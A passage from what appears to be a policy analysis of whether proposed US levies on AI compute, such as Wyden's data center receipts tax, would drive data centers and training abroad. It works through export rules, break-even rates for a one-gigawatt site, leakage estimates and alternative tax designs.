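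The war with Iran added a physical risk. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. In the Carnegie model, the UAE would drop to fourth if a war delayed its projects by a year and a half. In April, Epoch thought a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion, but could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

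Because of these risks, Brookings, another Washington think tank, started a project in August 2026 on frontier data centers overseas, with papers due over the following nine months. In the opening paper, Brookings asks which kinds of computing the United States should allow in which countries, and on what conditions. It lists four dangers. Spies or insiders could steal model weights, the host government could use its laws to demand data, the United States could come to depend on the host, and an enemy could attack the data center. Brookings has not yet estimated how likely or how serious any of these are. Google, which builds data centers, funds the project through its charitable arm, but Brookings takes no position in the paper on whether data centers should go abroad.

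Each of these dangers raises a developer's yearly cost of operating abroad to avoid a levy, either directly, through guards and insurance, or through the chance of losing the site. Finland or Canada would be physically safer than the Gulf, and both are close behind the United States in the Carnegie model.

### Moving chips that are already installed

AI chips are small enough to smuggle. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Some of the smuggled chips seem to have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Larger processors, such as those from the American company Cerebras, are harder to smuggle.

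Moving chips abroad legally and at scale requires a data center there with suitable power and cooling. It also takes the chips out of service, which is expensive. If a site holds $30 billion of servers with a useful life of five years, each idle month costs $500 million, so a three-month move costs $1.5 billion before freight. If the foreign building is ready, the owner would usually do better to fill it with new chips and keep the old ones running at home.

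Preventing existing chips from leaving a country would do little to keep AI training there, because new chips soon make up most of the world's computing capacity. That capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If that continues for two years, capacity will be almost 11 times what it is today, and the chips installed today will make up about 9% of the total. Where training happens will therefore depend on where new chips go. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, and they can be shipped from Taiwan to a data center in any country that can get them.

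### What the American export rules control

The US government still controls many of these shipments. Its export rules cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the chips are going. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and can require a license for a particular country, buyer or use.

US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, have already caused some computing to move between countries. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the chips rented time on them in data centers in those countries. This resembles moving to avoid a tax more closely than Bitcoin mining does, because the customers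 stayed in China and only their computing moved. But a ban is a much stronger reason to move than a moderate tax, and some of the chips served other customers or were smuggled into China.

BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November, effective four days later, that requires chip sellers to get a license to supply any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies, or those from other countries under an American arms embargo, remote use of more than a set amount of computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. That is about 760 H100 chips. Data centers that already provide more than the limit have 90 days to get a license.

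An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing work between buildings, because BIS adds up the computing at separate sites if a network lets them work as one. This suggests that regulators see linked data centers as a practical way to run large jobs. The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center in Singapore that starts to serve a Chinese customer above the limit needs American permission for the chips it already has.

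Sellers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the UAE, with an exception for preapproved companies, but Morrison Foerster's list of added countries leaves it out.

BIS may not have the power to do all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing as a service was outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

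These rules do little to stop an American developer from training abroad, though they are a bigger obstacle to becoming a foreign company. In the five named countries, the license requirement has an exclusion for users with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, though the seller must report the shipment. An American company could therefore probably train its next model in Malaysia, while in the UAE it would depend on approved partners. If it moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would lose the exclusion.

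### Could the company itself leave?

A frontier developer might want to leave the United States altogether, perhaps because of new regulation or a dispute with the government. To escape the government's control, it would have to take its chips, money, staff and models with it. There is a good argument that it couldn't, based on export rules, emergency powers, the company's dependence on American suppliers, and the government's willingness to act.

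Under the export rules, sending controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them. The president can tighten these rules without Congress, and the government has already used them to cut off the Chinese company Huawei. It could also press foreign chipmakers, which depend on American equipment and software, to stop supplying a company that had left.

A president who allows chip exports might still block an AI company from leaving. Skeptics point out that Washington has been letting chips go abroad. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell certain chips to China. The government also helped arrange the Gulf projects. But chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies, and the government can stop them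 later. An AI company that left would take profits out of the country and would be hard to force back.

The emergency powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign interest after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The president could use it to freeze a company's funds, or to forbid banks and cloud providers from helping it move. Presidents have interpreted the phrase broadly, but it isn't obvious that an American company's decision to leave would qualify, and a court might disagree with the president. The recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs under the same law shows that courts do set limits, though a freeze is a prohibition, which is closer to the law's usual use than a tax. Even if a court eventually lifted a freeze, a developer that couldn't pay for computing for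 several months would probably lose its place at the frontier.

The strongest reason to think frontier AI training would be hard to move is that developers depend on American suppliers. American companies own most of the data centers that frontier developers use and provide much of the developers' funding. Large foreign banks also need access to the American financial system, so few would help a company under American sanctions. A developer could not prepare to move abroad in secret, because the move would involve hundreds or thousands of people.

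Model weights are harder to control than the argument's supporters assume. They say that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but the January 2025 rule that put export controls on the weights of some advanced models was never enforced, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. An emergency order could still stop a transfer. Without one, a company has more freedom to send its weights abroad than its chips, and sending a copy takes hours.

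Staff can leave too. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral, and the US government did nothing to prevent it. People who leave take their knowledge but not the chips, money or trained models, so they start well behind their old employer. A steady flow of staff could matter over several years, especially if foreign investors paid for computing on a comparable scale.

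The US government's willingness to act is the hardest part to predict. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats American leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and politicians of both parties share this view. A frontier company's exit would be widely reported, and a president would be under great pressure to stop it. But a future president might care less, and blocking a move to Canada or France would cause a dispute with an ally. Companies also have few places to go, because a host country needs capital, electricity and independence from Washington, and most candidates lack at least one.

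A frontier company probably could not leave against the government's wishes and stay at the frontier. This weakens any threat to leave as an argument against regulation. The difficulty of leaving matters much less for a levy on compute, because a company can avoid many levies without escaping American control. The company can avoid a levy on data centers in the United States by renting computing in Finland while keeping its headquarters in San Francisco. It could avoid a levy on companies with American headquarters by moving its legal home and continuing to use data centers in Texas, though Washington might object to that as well.

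A developer could gradually shift much of its compute abroad without moving any chips, by building some of its new capacity there. Suppose it has 10 units of compute, all in the United States, and its total grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. If it puts half of each year's new capacity abroad, after two years it will have about 109 units, of which about 49 (45%) are abroad. This pace is unrealistic for the whole industry at present, since only 22% of the world's new computing power went outside the United States in the first half of 2026. One developer with a willing host government could manage it more easily.

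The US government could also stop American companies from building data centers abroad, but it has mostly encouraged them. President Trump has since threatened to tax the data centers they build overseas. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew a January 2025 rule that would have required the largest American operators to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

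## What would one country's levy on compute displace?

Members of the US Congress proposed several levies on compute in 2026, though none had become law by late November. The most developed comes from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax legislation. He published a white paper in August and a draft bill on 23 October, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). He will chair the committee in 2027 because his party won the Senate in November. His tax would apply to data centers in the United States, so a company might avoid it by computing abroad.

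### What the proposals would tax

Wyden wants a gross receipts tax, which is a tax on a firm's revenue with no deduction for costs. The August white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, put the rate in the low single digits. The October draft leaves the rate to be determined, but it would be higher for data centers that serve hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud businesses, according to *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. The summary also describes plans by Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* covers two House bills, by Greg Casar and Andrea Salinas.

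| Sponsor | What the levy would charge | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Revenue of data centers in the United States | Low single digits in August, undetermined in October |
| Gallego | Revenue of data centers | 10% |
| Casar | Tokens, the small units of data that AI models process | Linked to the unemployment rate |
| Salinas | Electricity used by data centers above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
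| Moreno | Tax breaks and other aid from state and local governments | 100% |

A receipts tax misses computing that a company supplies to itself. For example, a developer that trains models in its own data center has no sales there to tax. Without a special rule, a developer that rents a data center could escape the tax by buying it, without moving any computing abroad. The committee's staff therefore propose a deemed minimum for the largest companies, an estimate of the computing's value based on the cost of providing it. The estimate would include yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, part of the cost of buildings and machines, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. Each company would pay tax on this amount or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

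Suppose a company earns $4 billion a year from outside customers at one site and uses the rest of the site for its own models. If the deemed minimum is $10 billion, a 3% tax costs it $300 million instead of $120 million. The staff suggest applying this rule to any operator with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to any site where one customer uses more than half of the services and spends at least $2 billion a year on data centers.

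The tax proposed in the white paper would exempt equipment installed before 2024, except at the largest companies. If a fifth of a site's assets by cost are that old, its tax falls by 20%. The exemption would matter little for AI, because if growth continues at the recent rate of 3.3 times a year, the chips in place at the end of 2023 would be about 3% of the total three years later.

The staff left open how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers, but they would tax any services that data centers in space sold to American customers. If the operator claimed to be outside the United States, the staff would collect the tax from the customers' payments.

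The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish between taxing the stock of compute, meaning chips and data centers, and taxing the flow of AI services, such as generated text and images. According to Albrecht (2026), *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, they are more sympathetic to a tax on the flow, with an exemption for services that businesses buy. They compare a tax on computing resources to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", a line that Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* also quotes. The comparison applies to most of the American proposals. Wyden's tax is on revenue, but that revenue comes largely from selling computing to companies that use it to make something else. A tax on chips or data centers also covers training, which has no customers while it runs, whereas a tax on what consumers pay for AI services doesn't depend on where the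 developer trained the model.

### The case that compute would leave

Albrecht, an economist, argues that computing infrastructure can move, unlike land and most labor. He thinks an American tax would push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and lower taxes. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues that the tax would only redirect investment without slowing AI worldwide, which amounts to predicting a leakage rate of 100%. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, warn that Wyden's plan could send investment overseas because it doesn't cover data centers there.

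None of these critics estimates how much would move. ITIF names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as the newest places for investment, and links the interest in foreign sites to American officials' resistance to data centers at home. But no federal compute tax existed, so this is evidence about companies that can't get permission to build. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, and Representative Ted Lieu, whom Mayer Brown cites, make the same argument about blocking construction. Unlike a developer who can't get a permit, one who owes a tax can pay it and stay. Lincicome also predicts that companies would build data centers without subsidies, because demand is so strong. If he is right, they could probably also bear a levy as large as the lost subsidies.

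The critics' arguments also partly conflict. Albrecht and ITIF say that a compute tax would raise costs for everyone who uses AI, from drug companies to banks looking for fraud. If training could move to Canada at little cost, though, the tax would raise those costs very little. A tax could both raise costs and push computing abroad if only some computing can move, but neither effect would then be as large as the strongest version of each argument implies.

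Supporters have not produced an estimate either. The committee's staff argue that the tax would not endanger America's lead, and point out that hyperscalers will spend roughly $700 billion on data centers this year. But that figure doesn't measure how much companies care about building them in the United States. The staff's better argument is that the American lead and barriers other than tax may prevent much avoidance. This is worth taking seriously because, as the last section explained, building time, chip licenses and security all matter to developers. But the staff don't say how large a tax would outweigh these barriers.

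Much of the supporters' case is about the need for revenue and doesn't depend on whether companies would move. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that the leading AI developers are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while five large companies that supply or distribute AI received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, so that revenue would fall if AI replaced many workers. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supports Wyden's tax as long-term funding for workers and communities. However, the tax would raise no revenue from companies that left.

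The most specific figures come from Michel (2026), an opponent of the tax. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* uses the Tax Foundation's model of a data center that costs $1 billion, has revenue of $220 million a year and makes a 15% profit before tax, or $33 million. A 3% tax on its revenue would cost $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit. Existing taxes would already take 24% of the profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California, where the new tax would raise the total to 100%.

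Michel's figures also show that companies already run data centers in places with much higher taxes than elsewhere. The tax gap between Charlotte and Santa Clara County is 56% of profit, or about $18 million a year, almost three times the cost of the new tax. California is still one of the main American data center markets, though a small one for the home of Silicon Valley.

His calculation assumes that operators can't raise their prices. If every American data center owed the tax and customers had nowhere cheaper to go, operators could recover all of it by charging about 3.1% more. So an effective rate of 100% doesn't prove that data centers would close or leave. The main reason customers might refuse to pay more is that they could buy computing abroad.

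### Break-even for a one-gigawatt site

In this example, a company wants to build a new 1-gigawatt site, about the size of the largest in operation, in either the United States or another country. The table gives the assumptions, which are the same for both countries except where stated.

| Item | Assumption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build and equip | $38 billion | Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate for Stargate UAE |
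| Servers, including chips | $30 billion, lasting five years | Assumed split of the $38 billion |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | $8 billion, lasting 20 years | The remainder |
| Electricity | $0.5 billion a year | Assumed: 1 gigawatt all year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Staff, repairs and other running costs | $0.6 billion a year | Assumed |
| Receipts | $10 billion a year | Yearly costs of $7.5 billion, plus a third |
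| Opening a year late | $5 billion | Carnegie's 2026 estimate for 100 megawatts, times ten |

The receipts are the least certain figure. They follow the committee staff's method for a deemed minimum, with a margin chosen for this example. Michel's ratio of revenue to building cost would instead give $8.4 billion.

The servers cost the same in both countries, but they make the tax much larger because replacing them takes $6 billion of the $10 billion in yearly receipts. Costs that depend on location, such as the building, power and staff, come to about $1.5 billion a year.

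| Levy | Cost per year | Five years' levy as a share of the servers' price | Equivalent rise in power price, per kilowatt-hour | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.3 billion | 5% | 3.4 cents | About 4 months |
| 10% | $1 billion | 17% | 11 cents | 1 year |
| 50% | $5 billion | 83% | 57 cents | 5 years |

The last two columns give the rise in the power price and the delay in opening that would each cost the company as much as five years of the levy. A 10% levy costs twice as much as the site's electricity, so a company could pay three times as much for power abroad and be no worse off. Salinas's tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would cost this site $88 million a year, as much as a levy of about 0.9% on its receipts.

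The company builds abroad if the levy costs more than the disadvantages of the foreign site. The break-even rate is

levy = (cost of the delay ÷ years counted + extra yearly cost abroad) ÷ yearly receipts

If the foreign site opens a year late and the company looks five years ahead, the delay costs $1 billion a year, or 10% of receipts. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Foreign site compared with the American one | Break-even levy |
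|---|---|
| Opens at the same time, with the same costs | 0% |
| Opens six months late, with power 2 cents cheaper | 3% |
| Opens six months late | 5% |
| Opens a year late, with power 2 cents cheaper | 8% |
| Opens a year late | 10% |
| Opens a year late, with $0.3 billion a year more for security, insurance and risk | 13% |

A tax in the low single digits is therefore close to the break-even point for the best foreign sites and well below it for slower or riskier ones. On Epoch's schedule, Stargate UAE will take about half a year longer than the fastest large American sites, so its break-even tax is around 5%, or 3% if its power is 2 cents cheaper. Gallego's 10% tax would be enough to move a site to any safe country where the company could open within a year, if it could get the chips and the power.

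The number of years of savings the company counts matters as much as the length of the delay. If it expects Congress to repeal the levy after two years, avoiding a year's delay is worth paying a levy of up to 25%. If it plans for 15 years and discounts future savings at 8%, the break-even rate falls to about 6%. A frontier developer might lose far more than $5 billion by finishing its next model a year late, which would raise the break-even rate again. It also can't be sure of keeping the savings, because President Trump has threatened to tax American data centers abroad. He promised "a tremendous tax" but gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

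American sites can wait years for a grid connection, so a foreign site would sometimes open first. A company that chose a foreign site for that reason would have gone abroad even without the levy. Attributing its move to the levy would repeat the mistake of blaming Sweden's tax for all the Swedish shares that traded in London.

A 50% levy is far above the rates that Wyden and Gallego have named, but someone who wanted to slow AI sharply might consider it. It would turn the site's $2.5 billion yearly profit into an equal loss. Operators would have to double their prices to recover the whole levy. If a foreign site were available, no plausible delay or power bill abroad would keep a new site in the United States. Some computing would stop because customers would not pay the higher price.

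At 3%, the site would bring the treasury $300 million a year. Fifty such sites would raise $15 billion, less than 1% of the $2.0 trillion federal deficit in 2026. Albrecht quotes Korinek as saying that a compute tax would raise only a little money, and the example supports this. A much higher rate would raise more per site, but there would be fewer sites to tax.

The Wyden package also ends several tax breaks for new data centers. The most valuable is probably bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of its equipment in the first year. If the company in the example had to deduct the $30 billion for servers in five equal yearly amounts, the delay would cost it about $0.9 billion, assuming a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate. That equals a receipts tax of a little under 2%. A company with no taxable profit would lose less.

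Congress may pass this part first. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), by the law firm Akin, calls the tax breaks politically easy targets because some Republicans also want to remove them. Lautz and colleagues estimate that a separate bill by Senator Mark Warner to deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. They don't estimate how much data center construction would move abroad.

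Companies could avoid one of the draft's rules without moving abroad. The rule would stop private real estate investment trusts (property companies that can deduct the dividends they pay) from buying large data centers. According to the Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, publicly traded trusts could still own the same buildings and collect the same rent.

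### What would leave first

A levy would displace new sites before existing ones. Once the site in the example is running, its owner has paid for the building and the servers and spends only $1.1 billion a year on power, staff and repairs. Under a 50% levy the owner would still keep $5 billion of its receipts, so it would not close the site. It could ship its servers abroad, but it would do better to fill any foreign space with new chips, for the reasons given in the last section.

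When the servers wear out, the owner must choose again between home and abroad. It already has a building and a grid connection at home, while a new building abroad would cost about $0.4 billion a year. This raises the levy at which going abroad breaks even from 10%, for a company building from scratch, to 14%.

Exempting old equipment, as the white paper does for smaller companies, therefore spares the part of the tax base least likely to move abroad. The staff favor this because they want the companies behind the present building boom to pay. But a tax on both old and new sites would raise more money with the same amount of compute moving abroad.

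AI companies would respond to a levy much sooner than heavy industry responds to a carbon price. If capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, about 70% of the chips running at any time will be less than a year old. The delay would come mainly from construction, which can take three years. A study in the levy's first year would mostly measure sites companies had already committed to, while one in the fourth year might capture most of the effect.

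Training would move abroad before user-facing inference, because distance matters only when a user is waiting. A receipts tax with a deemed minimum charges both at the same rate, so a developer would get the same saving from moving either but would have more reason to keep user-facing inference where it is. If a developer uses 4 units of compute for training and research and 6 to answer American users, a levy just above the break-even rate might send most of its next 4 units of training and research compute abroad and leave the 6 units of inference in place.

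At existing data centers, cloud customers would leave before owners because they have no building to abandon. Suppose a customer spends $20 million a year on computing, and its American provider raises its price by 3% while a foreign one doesn't. Switching would save the customer $0.6 million a year. If moving the data and testing the software costs $1 million, the customer would come out ahead after 20 months.

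A foreign data center has a fixed number of chips. If those chips are already busy, new customers can get them only by outbidding existing ones, which raises the foreign price until switching no longer saves money. The largest developers are also tied to long contracts. In the first year or two, American operators would probably keep most of their customers, or replace the ones they lost by lowering their prices. They would then pay much of the levy themselves, as Michel assumes, which would later lead to fewer new American sites.

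Casar's token tax might have a different effect because its rate would follow the unemployment rate, which makes it hard to predict over the life of a data center. Companies would therefore value being able to switch locations. They might rent computing capacity abroad when the tax rate was high and return when it fell, unless the law also taxed tokens processed abroad for American users.

### How much the world total would fall

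The levy's effect on the world's compute depends on how much American compute it removes and how much of that reappears abroad. If customers spend the same amount on American computing whatever the levy, a 10% levy leaves 90% of their money to buy computing, so American compute falls by 10%. Of every 100 units of world compute, the United States has 72.

| Levy | American compute lost | World loss at 10% leakage | World loss at 50% leakage | World loss at 90% leakage |
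|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 36 | 32 | 18 | 3.6 |

A rate of 10% is within the range that the multinational study of the European carbon market allowed, and 90% is close to the result for Bitcoin mining. No one has measured the rate for AI, and the assumption about spending was chosen for convenience. If computing could leave easily, America would lose more than the table shows, and a larger share of that loss would reappear abroad.

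Even in the favorable column, the levy would slow AI only modestly. If compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, a 10% levy with 10% leakage, which leaves the world with 6.5% less compute, causes a delay of about three weeks. With 90% leakage, the same levy causes a delay of about two days. A 50% levy with 10% leakage causes a delay of about four months. These estimates assume that growth continues at the old rate after the one-time loss. A levy that also discouraged investment in new chip factories would cause a longer delay.

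The treasury loses the levy on all the American compute that disappears, regardless of the leakage rate. At 3%, that loss is small compared with the tax on the 70 units that remain.

### American companies abroad and foreign rivals

ITIF warns that a compute tax would weaken American leadership in innovation and infrastructure. The United States could lose ground in one without losing ground in the other. If Microsoft builds in Finland instead of Wisconsin, the United States loses infrastructure, but an American company still owns the compute. If a Chinese or French developer takes customers from an American one, the United States loses some of its lead in AI itself.

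Wyden's tax would not apply to OpenAI's computing in Abu Dhabi unless Congress extended it to foreign sites. The French developer Mistral would bear the tax if it rented computing in Texas and the operator passed the tax on. The tax would therefore put American companies at a disadvantage only to the extent that they rely more on American sites than their rivals do.

Suppose a levy removes 100 units of compute from the United States and adds 50 abroad, 40 of them owned by American companies. The leakage rate is 50%, and someone worried about the harm AI could do anywhere would count all 50 units the same. A government worried about national security would care more about the 10 units that rivals gained, though the other 40 would carry the security risks of any site abroad.

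Rivals would gain mainly by charging less. Suppose computing makes up 60% of an American developer's costs. If its suppliers pass on the levy in full, its total costs rise by about 2% with a 3% levy, about 7% with a 10% levy and 60% with a 50% levy. Customers are unlikely to give up a better model to save 2%, but many would switch to avoid a 60% price rise. Rivals would also need their own compute to serve them, and Europe and China together have much less than the United States. American companies abroad would therefore probably account for most of the relocation at first, especially under a low levy.

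Foreign compute can also grow through the market for chips, without any company relocating. If chip factories are making as many chips as they can, those that American sites don't buy go to someone else, probably at a lower price. This works like carbon leakage through cheaper fuel. American export rules would keep many of the chips out of China, so the likely buyers are American companies' foreign sites and customers in allied countries.

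Leakage through the chip market would be close to 100% at first, then shrink as lower prices led chipmakers to add less capacity. Leakage through relocation would grow as companies finished sites abroad. A government that measured leakage after one year might therefore find a high rate even though hardly any company had moved.

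## Could a levy on compute follow the activity abroad?

Wyden's tax would apply only within the United States because it is charged on the data center. A government could instead tax the chip, the company that trains the model, or the sale of the AI service to users. Each option would prevent some ways of avoiding the tax by moving abroad, but not others.

| What the levy attaches to | Closest parallel | Flight it stops | Flight it leaves open |
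|---|---|---|---|
| Site of the data center | Sweden's tax on brokers, carbon prices on factories | Moving the company's legal home | Building the next site abroad |
| Sale of the chip | British stamp duty on shares | Building abroad, moving the legal home | Buying chips made beyond the levy's reach |
| Company that trains the model | The EU's proposed transaction tax, charged by where a bank is established | Building or renting abroad | Moving the legal home, losing business to foreign developers |
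| Sale of the AI service to users | The EU's carbon border charge, taxes on digital services | Training abroad to serve customers at home | Training for customers elsewhere, models that are free to download |

### Taxing the chip

British stamp duty lasts because it applies to a share wherever the share trades. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since a data center in Finland needs much the same chips as one in Texas. The 1-gigawatt site in the last section buys $30 billion of servers every five years, so a 5% charge on them would cost it as much as a 3% tax on its receipts, wherever the site was.

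The United States would have trouble collecting a charge on chips. TSMC makes most of the leading chips in Taiwan, and those bound for Malaysia need not enter the United States. If they did, the Constitution would bar Congress from taxing their export. Congress could tax the worldwide revenue of American chip designers such as Nvidia. But Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, and a tax on sales would miss those, just as a receipts tax misses computing that a company supplies to itself. Taiwan could tax every chip as it left the factory, though it would risk losing orders to Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

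The United States has found one indirect way to charge for chips that go abroad. In January 2026 it put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, exempting those meant for American data centers. The chips it had agreed to let Nvidia sell to China had to pass through the United States for testing, so they incurred the tariff. This worked because buyers in China had few other legal sources, but a Finnish data center could avoid the tariff by having its chips sent directly from Taiwan.

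The American export rules show that a government can attach conditions to a chip and enforce them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it may act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or downgrading their export status, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). But an American levy could not reach chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei, which would become more attractive in other countries as American chips became more expensive.

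### Taxing the company

A levy on the company developing the AI would cover its computing wherever it took place. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so an American levy of this kind would reach most of the large sites abroad. A frontier developer also probably couldn't leave the United States against the government's wishes.

President Trump threatened a tax close to this on 20 November 2026. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told a White House news conference that American companies would not be allowed to build data centers abroad, then said they could but would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", and said his administration would not let a proposed data center in Finland go ahead. He gave no rate, starting date or list of companies. Google had announced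 in September that it would invest €13 billion in Finland, though that sum also covers clean energy and local partnerships.

*Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes several legal obstacles to the threat. Only Congress can create a federal tax, unless it has given the president a specific power, and Trump named no law that grants one. Presidents can impose some tariffs, but tariffs apply to imports, not to buildings in Finland. In February the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs.

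Trump's administration has since turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 to replace those tariffs. On 25 November it proposed new ones on goods from 14 economies, according to Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). Section 301 requires an investigation and a hearing, and it targets the practices of foreign governments, so it doesn't fit an American company that builds a data center abroad. The president has more control over the chips. He could have the export licenses for such sites refused, but such a ban would raise no money.

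Nothing concrete seems to have followed by early December. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that the White House summary of the news conference repeated the remarks, but no White House release that day set out a policy. From January, a tax would need the support of a Congress controlled by Democrats.

How much flight a company tax prevented would depend on its details. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* notes that Trump did not say whether the tax would cover sites that American companies only lease. If it didn't, a developer could have a foreign owner build the data center and then rent it from them. OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi is already close to that arrangement, since the Emirati company G42 is building it. Gulf suppliers might also gain. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres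 could be an opportunity* (2026), the chief executive of Strataphy, a Saudi maker of cooling systems, says it would be "fantastic news" if the restrictions extended to the American infrastructure companies he competes with.

A company tax would also hit sites that are abroad for reasons unrelated to tax. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, includes a colleague's observation that American companies often need foreign sites for reliability, for quick responses, and to comply with some countries' requirements that data stay within their borders. Australia's deputy prime minister also cited reliability, saying American companies have reason to keep some infrastructure outside the United States in case something goes wrong there.

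The effect of taxing foreign sites depends on the rate. Suppose Congress passed Wyden's tax at 3% and charged American companies the same 3% on their computing abroad. The company in the last section's example would owe $300 million a year whether it built in Texas or Finland, so the tax would give it no reason to prefer either. A "tremendous" tax on foreign sites alone would stop companies from moving abroad and also push them to bring home computing that serves Finns. Finnish customers would then probably buy more computing from European providers, which would not owe the tax.

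### Taxing the sale

A levy on sales to users doesn't depend on where the servers or the seller's headquarters are, so a seller can escape it only by giving up those customers. The Senate staff's proposal for data centers in space works this way.

Few sellers would give up a large market over a moderate levy. Suppose a developer sells $8 billion of AI services a year in the United States and spends $4 billion running the models for those customers. A 10% levy on sales would cost it $800 million a year, but leaving would cost it the $4 billion margin. In a country where it sells $20 million a year, the levy would be $2 million, and the cost of registering and filing returns might matter more than the tax.

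Governments already collect taxes on services that don't pass through customs. Since 2003 the EU has required foreign companies that sell digital services to European consumers to charge value-added tax at the rate of the customer's country. Sellers use billing addresses, bank details and internet addresses to determine where the customer is. Some consumers will misstate their location to save a few percent, but most won't bother. Multinationals are a bigger problem, because they could buy AI services through a subsidiary in an untaxed country and share them across the group. To prevent this, the law would have to charge such a company according to where its staff use the service.

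The EU is now discussing a levy with the same basic design on some digital services. It would take 3% of net turnover from online advertising, platforms that connect buyers and sellers, and the use of data that users generate. AI subscriptions are not on the list. The levy would apply to companies with at least €750 million of turnover worldwide and €50 million from digital activities in the EU, according to Playtech's *Europa ar pune o nouă taxă pe Google, Meta și Amazon*, a Romanian news report based on one by Politico. Every member state must agree to the levy, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta, Germany and the Netherlands all have reservations.

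Retaliation is the main risk for any country other than the United States. The State Department said in November that it opposed the European plan because it considers such taxes discriminatory, according to LB.ua's *Трамп застеріг ЄС від запровадження загальноєвропейського податку для технологічних гігантів* (2026). In August 2025 Trump had threatened higher tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries that tax digital services (Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants digital taxes on U.S. services axed worldwide*). A European levy on AI services would fall mostly on American companies, and Europe depends on the United States for the chips in its data centers.

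A tax on sales is a good way to raise revenue, but it does little to discourage training in particular. A company that trained its model with a thousand times more computing than a rival would pay the same tax on each dollar of sales. To charge for the computing itself, a government would need something closer to the EU's carbon charge.

### A border charge on training

Such a charge would apply to a service when the developer had trained the model abroad. Following the European formula, it would be

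charge = levy rate × value of the training compute × share of the model's sales made at home − levy already paid abroad on that share

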